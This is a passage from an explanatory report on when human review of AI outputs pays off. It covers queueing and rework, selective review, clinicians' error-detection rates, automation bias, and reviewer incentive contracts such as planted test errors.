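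Saving average work matters more when the team is busier. In this example, AI drafts with 12 minutes of review would shorten the wait if more than about 0.93 tasks arrived per hour, because the manual team would be close to overload. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, where AI saves 15% of the average work, it starts to shorten the wait at about 0.76 tasks per hour.

### When more review shortens the wait

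Suppose the team reviews more carefully, spending 0.4 hours (24 minutes) on each draft, and the chance of an escaped error falls from 5% to 1%. The average work per task falls again, to 0.5 hours, because the extra 12 minutes of review prevent 24 minutes of rework on average. The wait falls to about 0.8 hours, less than half the wait without AI.

A fall from 5% to 1% in 12 minutes means that k is about 8, slightly below the invoice reviewer's 10, and that a quarter of the drafts initially contained an error. The same curve gives the waiting time for other amounts of review.

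| Review per draft | Chance that an error escapes | Average work per task | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 2.5 hours | Grows without limit |
| 12 minutes | 5% | 0.70 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 24 minutes | 1% | 0.50 hours | 0.8 hours |
| 36 minutes | 0.2% | 0.62 hours | 0.5 hours |
| 48 minutes | 0.04% | 0.80 hours | 0.8 hours |
| 60 minutes | 0.008% | 1.00 hours | 2.0 hours |

Increasing review to about 35 minutes per draft speeds up this workflow, and reviewing for longer slows it down. The average work per task is lowest with about 22 minutes of review. A manager who wanted only to minimize working hours would therefore review less than one who wanted to minimize waiting. Between about 22 and 35 minutes, extra review takes more time than it saves, but it prevents some of the long repairs that hold everyone up.

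Reviewing each AI draft for 24 minutes instead of 12 also lets the team handle more tasks, nearly two per hour instead of at most 1.4. If 1.2 tasks arrive per hour, a team working by hand keeps falling further behind. According to Bartolucci and Vivo's condition for a stable queue, the team would have to use AI drafts for more than 56% of tasks to keep up if it reviewed each draft for 12 minutes, but for only a little over a third if it reviewed each for 24.

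These results assume that rework returns to the team that did the review. If another department makes the repairs, the reviewing team's tasks wait about one minute with 12 minutes of review and almost six minutes with 24. In the team's own records, review would then appear only to add delay. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI will look cheaper than it is when customers, auditors or other teams outside the measured workflow have to deal with its errors.

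The example also exaggerates the effect of long repairs in some workplaces, because the formula treats a task's review and repair as one uninterrupted job for the whole team. If a team set a long repair aside to clear short tasks, or gave it to one member while the others carried on, most tasks would not have to wait for it. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that careful review may catch the most serious errors first, which would shorten the remaining repairs. But tasks that arrive in bursts wait longer than the formula predicts. The paper illustrates its results with chosen parameters and simulations, not with records from a firm. A firm would find the variability of the work hardest to measure, since rare repairs determine most of it.

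### Why busy reviewers check less

A long line raises the cost of reviewer time because each hour of review delays more tasks. The effort formula includes this cost in w. If each hour of review at the invoice firm delays other payments at a cost of another $100 at the end of the quarter, w doubles to $200. The best review time then falls from 8.3 minutes to 4.2 at an error rate of 8%, and from 4.2 minutes to zero at an error rate of 4%. The firm's best escape rate doubles to 4%.

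Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that when reviewers have a backlog, it is rational for them to check fewer drafts and spend less time on each one they check. In one of their illustrations, riskier drafts become more common, which lengthens the queue. Reviewers respond by raising the chance of error below which they skip a draft from 11% to 33%. Busy periods can also bring harder cases, such as urgent legal work or end-of-quarter reporting, so reviewers may check least when errors are most common.

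This result treats the loss from an escaped error as fixed while the queue grows. But if the error comes back to the same team, the hours of rework also cost more when the team is busy. Pricing those hours at w, the total loss is L + wR, and it is worth checking any draft whose chance of error exceeds

w / (k(L + wR)).

This threshold stays below 1/(kR) however high w gets, which is about 1.2% for the team with ten-hour repairs. Congestion is therefore a good reason to check less when the reviewers' time is scarce and errors do their harm elsewhere, but a much weaker reason when escaped errors keep the reviewers busy.

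Some evidence suggests that people review less well when they have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that when outputs need more review time than reviewers have, some go unreviewed or all of them get less attention. It cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid. Because the examiners did not choose those hours, the research supports the claim that shorter reviews are worse, but not that busy reviewers shorten them by the right amount.

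### Choosing what to review

If the firm can estimate each output's chance of error, it can review selectively by applying the effort formula to each one. In the earlier case, half of the invoice firm's payments go to unfamiliar suppliers and have a 7% error rate, while the rest have a 1% rate. If the firm can't tell the two groups apart, it does best to review every payment for 4.2 minutes, which gains $3.07 per payment. If it can, it does best to review each payment to an unfamiliar supplier for 7.5 minutes and skip the rest. That gains an average of $6.24 per payment, takes less reviewer time in total, and lets through errors in 1.5% of payments instead of 2%.

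The gain depends on how well risky outputs can be distinguished from safe ones, and an AI system's own confidence can be a poor guide. Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, studied an accounting system in which bookkeepers check how an AI model has categorized transactions. They compared the model's confidence score with a separate estimate of whether a bookkeeper would accept its answer. If bookkeepers reviewed only the 20% of transactions ranked riskiest, they would miss 36.3% of the necessary corrections using the confidence score and 29.1% using the separate estimate.

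Sinha and Pandey, who work for an accounting software company, attribute the difference to better calibration, meaning that outputs with an estimated 10% chance of error are wrong 10% of the time. Their figures suggest that better ranking explains it instead. Recalibrating the confidence score made its probabilities more accurate but hardly improved how well it separated transactions that needed correction from those that didn't. When a firm can review only a fixed number of outputs, only the ranking matters, because the firm starts with the riskiest output and works down. Calibration matters when the firm sets a threshold, such as the invoice firm's 2%.

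The number of reviews mattered too. The published percentages imply that about 26% of these transactions needed correction, so reviewing 20% would miss at least 23% of the corrections even with a perfect signal. With the better of the two real signals, nearly one in ten unreviewed transactions would have needed correcting. A firm with a 2% threshold for such errors would need many more reviews. These figures count every change a bookkeeper made as a real correction, though some were not.

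Agreement between AI systems is another common signal. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates when it misleads. In the paper's model, nine AI agents vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases they share flawed evidence and are usually wrong together. A verifier, who is wrong 2% of the time, can check about a quarter of the cases.

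If flawed evidence makes each agent wrong 80% of the time, 7.9% of final answers are wrong when the verifier checks the closest votes, compared with 9.1% when it checks cases at random. If flawed evidence makes each agent wrong 90% of the time, checking the closest votes is worse than checking at random, with 10% of final answers wrong compared with 9.4%. In this second case, unanimous votes are wrong 24% of the time, because when all nine agents agree, they have often relied on the same bad source. Sending the verifier where a check prevents the most errors means starting with the unanimous votes, and it lowers the error rate to 6.7%.

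An accurate estimate of p isn't enough to rank outputs for review, because the first hour of review reduces the expected loss at a rate of kpL. Review is therefore most useful when an output is likely to be wrong and its errors are easy to find and fix but would cause large losses if missed. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar ranking on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half of the answers were wrong, and reviewers could check 144. Nearly all the answers selected by either risk alone or the value of review were wrong, but about 102 of those selected by value could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 43 of those selected by risk.

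The value ranking favored wrong numbers, which are easy to replace. In one run, it left unreviewed every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence, and more of the severity-weighted harm remained. The test also gave no credit for withholding a wrong answer that nobody could correct, though a human reviewer could often withhold it. The definition of a fixable error can therefore determine which errors a firm never reviews.

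Recent errors may also help a reviewer decide how closely to check. The all-or-none rule for a single stream of outputs assumed that errors are independent, but an AI agent that misreads a file may base its next steps on the mistake. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, examined records of coding agents and of agents doing other multi-step tasks. In both sets, models that used earlier errors predicted later ones better than models that didn't. The analysis was exploratory, and one set had only 52 errors in its test sessions. If the pattern holds, a reviewer who finds an error should check the agent's next steps more closely, then ease off as time passes without another.

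### False alarms and missed errors

Reviewing only flagged actions can be worthwhile even when errors are rare, but not if too many of the flags are false alarms. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a signal that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms per million. If the signal also flags 90% of harmful actions, and one action in 1,000 is harmful, about 8% of the flagged actions are harmful. That is well above the invoice firm's 2% threshold, so reviewing them pays, although reviewing every action would not. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful, fewer than 1% of the flagged actions are harmful, and reviewing them loses money.

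A firm that reviews only flagged outputs will not find out what the flagging signal misses. Jarmak therefore recommends that people also review a sample of unflagged cases, including the types on which the signal is most likely to fail. Bartolucci and Vivo give another reason for some random checks. In areas such as fraud detection, people who learn which cases escape scrutiny can make their own cases look similar.

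For the invoice firm, reviewing a random 2% of the low-risk payments for about four minutes each would cost nine cents per low-risk payment, after subtracting the losses it prevents. A four-minute review finds only about half of the errors, so the firm would have to double the error rate it found to estimate the true rate.

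## Do human reviewers catch the errors that AI makes?

The example assumes that the invoice firm's reviewer catches 70% of the errors, but early experiments on how people work with AI give little reason to expect that much. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion.

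On average, humans and AI working together performed worse than the better of the two working alone. The gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). They seemed to do better on open-ended creative tasks (g = 0.19), although that gain rests on 34 results and could be chance. Approving or rejecting an AI output is a choice between fixed options, while editing a draft is partly creative work and so may go better.

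### Better than the person or better than the AI?

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with two tasks from an earlier study. Both tasks used the same interface, and the AI was equally accurate on each.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | Gain over people alone | Gain over AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
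| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | +9 points | +17 points |

Working with the AI improved people's results more on the hotel reviews than on the birds. But adding people to the AI made its hotel results worse and its bird results much better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the AI if they are good at the task, but not otherwise.

A firm deciding whether to pay someone to check its AI output needs to know whether a person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. Many studies report only whether the combination does better than people alone, which helps a firm decide whether to give its workers an AI system. The combination usually does better than people alone, by g = 0.64 in the pooled experiments. That figure is still useful where law or ethics rules out leaving the decision to the AI.

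The overall result of −0.23 compares the human and AI together with whichever of them did better alone, so it understates what a reviewer adds to a weak AI. In the bird task, the two together beat the better partner by 9 points, but they beat the AI by 17. When the AI is the better partner, the baseline is the AI itself, and on those tasks adding a person made the results worse. AI systems have improved greatly since 2023, so the AI is now the better partner on more tasks.

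### Reviewers who never learn the outcome

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examine the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn. In a typical experiment, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

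With feedback, the human-AI combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). A plausible reason is that people can learn which explanations to trust only if they see how the cases turn out.

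None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so other features of those ten papers could explain the difference. Feedback may also help without making anyone better at catching errors. In three studies with data on individual trials, participants learned to side with a more accurate AI when the available signals allowed it. People who learn to defer stop making the final decisions less accurate than the AI's, but a firm could get the same result by skipping the review.

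### Repaired and spoiled answers

A reviewer raises accuracy by correcting errors and lowers it by making correct answers wrong. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) shows that the net effect can differ between two AI reviewers with the same score. Each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly on its own. They reviewed the answers of a third model, which had 786 right. One reviewer corrected 98 errors but made 122 correct answers wrong, leaving 762 right. The other corrected 93 errors and made 66 correct answers wrong, leaving 813 right.

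Write f, as before, for the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and suppose that each false rejection replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Review then raises accuracy only when

pd > (1 − p)f,

which means that the AI's error rate must exceed f/(d + f). For Bui and Mai's two reviewers, the thresholds are about 25% and 16%. The third model's error rate was 21.4%, so one reviewer made its answers worse and the other made them better. This is before counting any cost of the reviewer's time.

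The reviewer that detects the most errors doesn't always improve accuracy the most. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), an AI model that reviewed its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not rise significantly. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. The self-reviewing model did little damage only because the model revising the answers kept the original in 15 of the 18 cases where the reviewer had rejected a correct answer.

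In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw an AI system's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the published counts imply that the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time.

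Of the AI's 736 answers, 92 were wrong. The physicians' final answer was right in 31 of those cases, so d was 34%. Their final answer was wrong in 67 of the 644 cases the AI got right, so f was 10%. If we treat the physicians as reviewers of the AI, they added a net 36 errors. At those rates, their review would have raised the AI's accuracy only if the AI had been wrong more than about 24% of the time.

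The system in this study used Llama-4 Scout, a model that a clinic can run on its own computers. With GPT-5 instead, the system answered 93% of a larger set of such questions correctly. If the physicians had corrected wrong answers and changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rates as before, they would have lowered the GPT-5 system's accuracy to about 86%. But they might have deferred more to a better system and changed fewer right answers.

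### How many errors do reviewers catch?

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

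With 30% of the suggestions wrong, overall accuracy at these rates works out to about 62% for the least experienced readers and 71% for the most experienced. A reader who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. Some of the apparent false rejections may be ordinary differences in how radiologists use the rating scale.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors.

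| What people reviewed | Errors caught (d) | Correct outputs rejected (f) | Error rate above which review raises accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to dermatology questions | 34% | 10% | 24% |
| Mammogram ratings, least experienced readers | 20% | 20% | 51% |
| Mammogram ratings, most experienced readers | 46% | 18% | 28% |
| Ratings of teaching videos | 44% | 10% | 19% |

The last column assumes that whenever a reviewer rejects a correct output, a wrong one replaces it. If the reviewer only sends the output back and it returns unchanged, the firm loses time but no accuracy, and the threshold is lower.

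Review can cost more than it saves if reviewers miss too many errors, even if they never reject correct output. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a study in which physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the erroneous AI-drafted replies to patients. A reviewer who caught only a third of the invoice firm's errors would save the firm $6.67 per payment, less than the $8 the review costs.

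Reviewers catch far more errors in some kinds of work. *For the record*, a survey of research on automatic note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, which implies a detection rate of about 88%. A garbled word is visible on the page and often makes no sense in context. But the survey warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

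Plans for using AI sometimes take for granted that reviewers will catch most errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on US food benefit payments, where an AI system flags possible errors and a person corrects them. It assumes that people correct 80% of the real errors among the flagged cases. When people check only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions reach the target for payment errors if reviewers correct all the real errors in those cases, but 17 do if reviewers correct 60%. Reviewers can use the flags to see where to look, so 80% may be realistic, but the simulation cannot confirm it.

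### Physicians working with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first randomized trials to compare physicians using a language model with physicians using conventional resources. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts, 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who used it gained almost nothing from a tool that outperformed them.

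Physicians have since gained more from AI, but they still do not reliably improve on it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which Everett and colleagues tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Physicians diagnosed better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. In *RareLens* (2026), physicians assessed cases of rare disease before seeing a model's output. The output substantially improved their performance, but they still did worse than the model alone.

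*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured harm as well as accuracy. In the study, 101 US physicians wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each physician handled two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The score gave severe errors 24 times the weight of mild ones. Access to AI raised the physicians' scores, but not to the level of leading models working alone.

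Many physicians hardly used the model, and those who used it exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average. They also left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculate that if physicians had added every recommendation from GPT-5.4 to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which penalizes a plan for leaving out follow-up advice that a physician might take for granted. The results might also have been different if the physicians had been checking a finished plan instead of writing their own with the AI's help.

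Some radiologists using AI scored higher than the AI did alone. In *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), six radiologists rated mammograms with and without a system built by the researchers who ran the test. On a 100-point measure that gives each rating category equal weight, the AI alone scored 52.9. Senior radiologists scored 51.1 alone and 55.0 with the AI, and their average reading time fell from 52 seconds to 24. Mid-level radiologists went from 46.1 to 56.4. Luck may explain much of the result, because only six radiologists took part and the mid-level ones outscored the senior ones when using the AI.

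Larger trials often don't compare AI alone with AI plus human review, which is the comparison a firm would need. MASAI, a large randomized trial of mammography screening cited in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026), compared AI-supported screening with the standard practice of two readings without AI. Neither group used AI alone, so the trial cannot show what the radiologists added.

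*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which cardiologists using an AI system made fewer errors than those without it and produced assessments that experts preferred. It also reports that the cardiologists usually spotted the AI's hallucinations, and that they found clinically significant ones in 6.5% of its responses. But the trial did not test the AI alone, and the 6.5% figure excludes any hallucinations the cardiologists missed.

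Most of these reviewers were clinicians, whose work suits such experiments because many cases have an established answer. Programmers, lawyers and accountants may catch a different share of errors in their own fields, especially if they can run a test or look up a record that shows whether the AI was right.

### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received error-free ChatGPT-4o recommendations for six cases, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. The top diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time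 in the first group and 76.1% of the time in the second.

If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the second group was right in about 62% of the altered ones. That is a better detection rate than in most of the other experiments, but it also means that wrong advice raised the physicians' error rate from under 10% to about 38%. Consulting the AI was voluntary, so some physicians may have avoided its errors by not reading its advice.

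Evidence that should help a reviewer check an AI's answer can make a wrong answer more convincing. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians started with the right answer in 48 decisions where the AI was wrong. They kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. A source can discuss the right disease without showing that the answer is correct. The numbers are small and the sources weren't randomly assigned, so the results don't prove that the citations caused the physicians to abandon their answers.

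People also defer more to AI when its answer is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The people AI helps most may be the least able to catch its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions markedly reduced the gains. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the least experienced radiologists caught less than half as many errors as the most experienced.

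People also anchor on the first answer they see. The dermatology physicians had already committed to their own answers, and in 61 of the 67 cases where they spoiled a correct AI answer, they had started out wrong and stayed wrong. A reviewer who reads the AI's draft first will probably anchor on the draft instead, and so spoil fewer correct outputs but also catch fewer errors. Changing the order of work should therefore move d and f in the same direction.

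Reviewers can also make mistakes by trusting AI too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) cites an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which 227 radiologists gave the AI's assessments of chest X-rays too little weight. A reviewer who does this will replace correct outputs with wrong ones, even without automation bias.

Reviewers who resist the AI's influence can still miss its errors if they make mistakes on the same questions. Questions that were hard for the AI tended to be hard for the dermatology physicians too. Their first answers were wrong on 48% of the questions that the AI got wrong, compared with 27% of those it answered correctly. When a physician's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong, the physician never ended up with the right one. The physicians therefore caught 34% of the AI's errors, since they first gave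 the right answer to 52% of the questions it got wrong and kept that answer 65% of the time.

Training these physicians to stand by their own judgment could have raised their detection rate to 52% at most. Going further would have required reviewers who knew different things from the AI, or who had the time and sources to find the answer. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when AI models checked each other. Teams that combined models from different companies did better than models from one company reviewing their own work, presumably because their errors overlapped less.

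### What only the reviewer knows

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what people could gain from AI and what they lose by using it badly. Let v(A) be the value of the AI's information, defined as the most it could reduce the expected loss from a decision. Similarly, v(H) is the value of the person's information, and v(A, H) is the value of both when combined perfectly. A real person falls short of v(A, H) by some penalty, B.

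The AI therefore improves on the person alone when v(A, H) − v(H) is greater than B. By the same reasoning, the person improves on the AI alone when

v(A, H) − v(A) > B.

The left side is the value of what the reviewer knows beyond the AI's answer. A reviewer who knows nothing more can at best leave the answer as it was. The reviewer can get this extra knowledge from the same material the AI used. For example, adding up an invoice again gives the reviewer information that the AI's total lacks. A claims handler who has just spoken to the customer also has information that the AI could not have had.

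Amin and colleagues derive the penalty from one mistake they call correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know. Suppose a physician thinks a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not, and then sees a test result that raises the probability to 80%. An AI that has read only the same test also reports 80%. The physician has learned nothing from the AI and should stay at 80%. If the physician counts the AI's report as separate evidence, the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and the probability rises to 94%.

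How much harm this does depends on how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's. When overlap is low, the person with AI does better than either alone until the AI becomes very good, and then the AI does better by itself. When overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the person worse, a stronger one helps, and a still stronger one does best alone. When overlap is high, the person with AI is never the best option. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

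This result comes from a model, and its last step assumes that people make the same mistake forever. It also gives a reason to choose reviewers for what they know that the AI doesn't, and to have them check only that. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that tested such a division of labor by assigning separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. In those experiments, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.22), but with only four results, the difference could be due to chance.

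### Reviewers in real workplaces

Detection rates in real work could be higher or lower than the experiments suggest. Chanda and colleagues' physicians could not examine a patient, ask a colleague or open a textbook, any of which might have helped them catch errors. But the physicians in Pakistan had errors in half of their cases, while a reviewer at work may go weeks without seeing one, and rare errors may be easier to miss.

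Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. At a large academic health system, 389 radiologists read the scans, some before and some after the system introduced an AI tool approved by US regulators. The AI checked each new scan and moved those with a suspected clot to the top of the radiologist's queue. Radiologists agreed with the AI on 97% of the scans where it found no clot and 84% of those it flagged. The disagreements show that they were using their own judgment, but we can't tell from these rates whether the radiologist or the AI was right.

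Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned from later evidence that more of the flags were correct than they had thought, which would mean fewer false rejections. Or they may have started checking less carefully, which would mean they missed more of the AI's errors. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same after radiologists began using the AI, while each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled. That is reassuring, but death rates are only a rough measure of how well radiologists check the AI's flags.

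Later scans provide some evidence about individual decisions. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that the second scan showed no clot. The original diagnosis may have been a mistake, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of patients came back for such a scan, and they were probably not typical. For most patients, the radiologists also had no second scan to show them whether they had been right to overrule the AI.

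Even a reviewer who knows the context may lose time by starting from an AI draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI-drafted replies with real ones and concluded that physicians may need longer to edit a draft than to write the reply themselves.

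Radiologists also differed in how often they rejected the AI's flags. Even after five years, some rejected half and others almost none. If both groups saw similar patients, either the first was dismissing real clots or the second was accepting false alarms. The hospital's average agreement of 84% describes neither group, and a detection rate averaged over all its radiologists could be just as misleading.

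## Why can careful review cost more as errors become rarer?

The formula for the best review time assumed a reviewer who wants what the firm wants. But careful checking takes effort, and a firm often can't tell whether a reviewer examined a payment or glanced at it and clicked "approve". If the AI is nearly always right, careful and careless reviewers get nearly the same results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this problem the "human-AI contracting paradox" in a 2025 working paper. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* explains that workers realize a careful check will probably find nothing, so they put in less effort, and motivating them costs more as the AI improves.

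### A bonus for avoiding failures

Suppose a careful check costs the invoice firm's reviewer $2 worth of effort and catches 70% of errors, while a glance takes no effort and catches none. This example omits the $8 from the earlier ones, so the reviewer's effort is the only cost of review. The firm can't observe that effort, only whether a payment later turns out to be wrong, and it pays the reviewer a bonus, B, for each payment that doesn't.

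A payment turns out right with probability 1 − p after a glance and 1 − p(1 − d) after a careful check. Care therefore raises the chance of earning the bonus by pd, and the reviewer will take care only if pd × B is at least $2. The smallest bonus that works is

B = 2/(pd).

To get a careful check, the firm would have to offer a bonus of $286 per payment at an error rate of 1%, and $2,857 at 0.1%. It would pay the bonus almost every time, because almost every payment is right anyway. At an error rate of 1%, a careful check would therefore cost the firm about $285, though it takes only $2 of effort and saves the firm $3.50 on average.

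This price is so high because pay cannot be negative. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) makes the same assumption in a model that includes Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. If the firm could fine the reviewer $286 for each failure, it could offer a fee of $2.86 per payment. On average, a careful reviewer would lose 86 cents of that in fines and keep $2, which covers the effort, while a careless one would lose the whole fee. Careful review would then cost the firm $2 at any error rate. But at an error rate of 0.1%, the fine would have to be $2,857, and it would sometimes fall on a reviewer who had checked carefully and missed the error.

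According to Knowledge at Wharton, a firm facing this problem may delay adopting advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. By the same arithmetic, the less reliable AI can be the better choice when failures are expensive, say $50,000 each.

| AI's error rate | Average bonus | Loss from escaped errors | Total with careful review | Total without review |
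|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | $203 | $210 | $413 | $700 |
| 1.0% | $285 | $150 | $435 | $500 |
| 0.9% | $317 | $135 | $452 | $450 |
| 0.8% | $356 | $120 | $476 | $400 |

With the worst AI in the table, which has an error rate of 1.4%, the firm pays for careful review and its total cost is $413 per payment. If the error rate falls to 0.9%, the firm's cheapest option is to drop review, but its total cost rises to $450 per payment. The share of payments that go out wrong also more than doubles, from 0.42% to 0.9%. This happens only in a narrow range of error rates. At 0.8%, the firm is better off with no review than it was with careful review at 1.4%.

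### Can a better contract avoid the problem?

Yin and colleagues prove that if a reviewer's pay depends only on whether their final outputs are correct, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate, p, approaches zero. This applies to payments based on random spot checks, agreement with other reviewers, or overall accuracy, as well as to a simple bonus for each correct output. When pay is proportional to the number of correct outputs, the required payment grows at least as fast as 1/p. For other rules, they prove only a slower minimum growth, proportional to log(1/p) if the reviewer cares only about average pay.

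The cost grows this way when reviewers are judged on the same number of outputs as errors become rarer. A firm can pay much less by judging them on longer records. At an error rate of 1%, a careful reviewer has a 74% chance of getting through 100 payments without a failure, and a careless one has a 37% chance. A bonus of $534 for 100 payments without a failure is enough to make care worthwhile for the reviewer, and it costs the firm an average of about $4 per payment instead of $285. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, a bonus based on 100 payments would cost about $30 per payment, but one based on 1,000 payments would again cost about $4.

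Under such a scheme, a reviewer who hears about a failure halfway through the batch has no reason to check the rest, and a careful reviewer earns nothing about a quarter of the time. The firm also must wait for failures to come to light, which may take months. The paradox is therefore most serious where failures surface late or each reviewer handles few outputs.

The firm could instead pay for each error the reviewer catches. At an error rate of 1%, the reward must again be $286, but the firm owes it on only 0.7% of payments, so the average cost per payment is $2. At 0.1%, the reward rises to $2,857 and the average cost is still $2. Yin and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only rules that depend on whether the final version is right. Here the firm also compares the AI's draft with the reviewer's version.

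The reward works only if someone confirms that the draft was wrong. That is easy when the correct amount is printed on an invoice, but confirming a corrected diagnosis may take another expert as long as the original review. Even if false alarms earned nothing, a reviewer could reject every payment without looking, catch every error and earn $2.86 per payment. The firm could prevent this by charging about $3 for each false alarm or by paying only for rejections that come with the right figure.

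Even then, the reviewer's income would be erratic, because at an error rate of 0.1%, a careful reviewer finds an error about once in 1,400 payments. A reviewer who earns $2,857 for each error found also has little reason to help the firm fix what causes the errors.

### Planted test errors

A firm can show reviewers more errors without passing more on to customers. In Yin and colleagues' scheme, the firm plants errors in a small share of the AI's outputs, called sentinel tasks, and pays the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. Reviewers can't tell which errors are planted, so they have to look for all of them and find real ones too. If the invoice firm plants errors in 2% of payments, a bonus of $143 per planted error is enough to motivate careful review, and it costs an average of $2 per payment however rare real errors become.

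The firm already knows the right answer to each planted error, so it doesn't need an expert to confirm the catch. But it must keep any planted errors that the reviewer misses from taking effect. Yin and colleagues suggest creating these errors by either altering correct outputs or reusing the AI's past mistakes. Altered outputs are easy to produce in quantity but may not resemble the AI's real mistakes, and a firm with a very reliable AI will have few past mistakes to reuse.

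Companies that pay people to label data already use test questions with known answers. Unlike planted errors, these are usually questions the AI gets right, so someone who accepts every suggestion will pass. Yin and colleagues' theorem covers these test questions, which become less useful as the AI improves.

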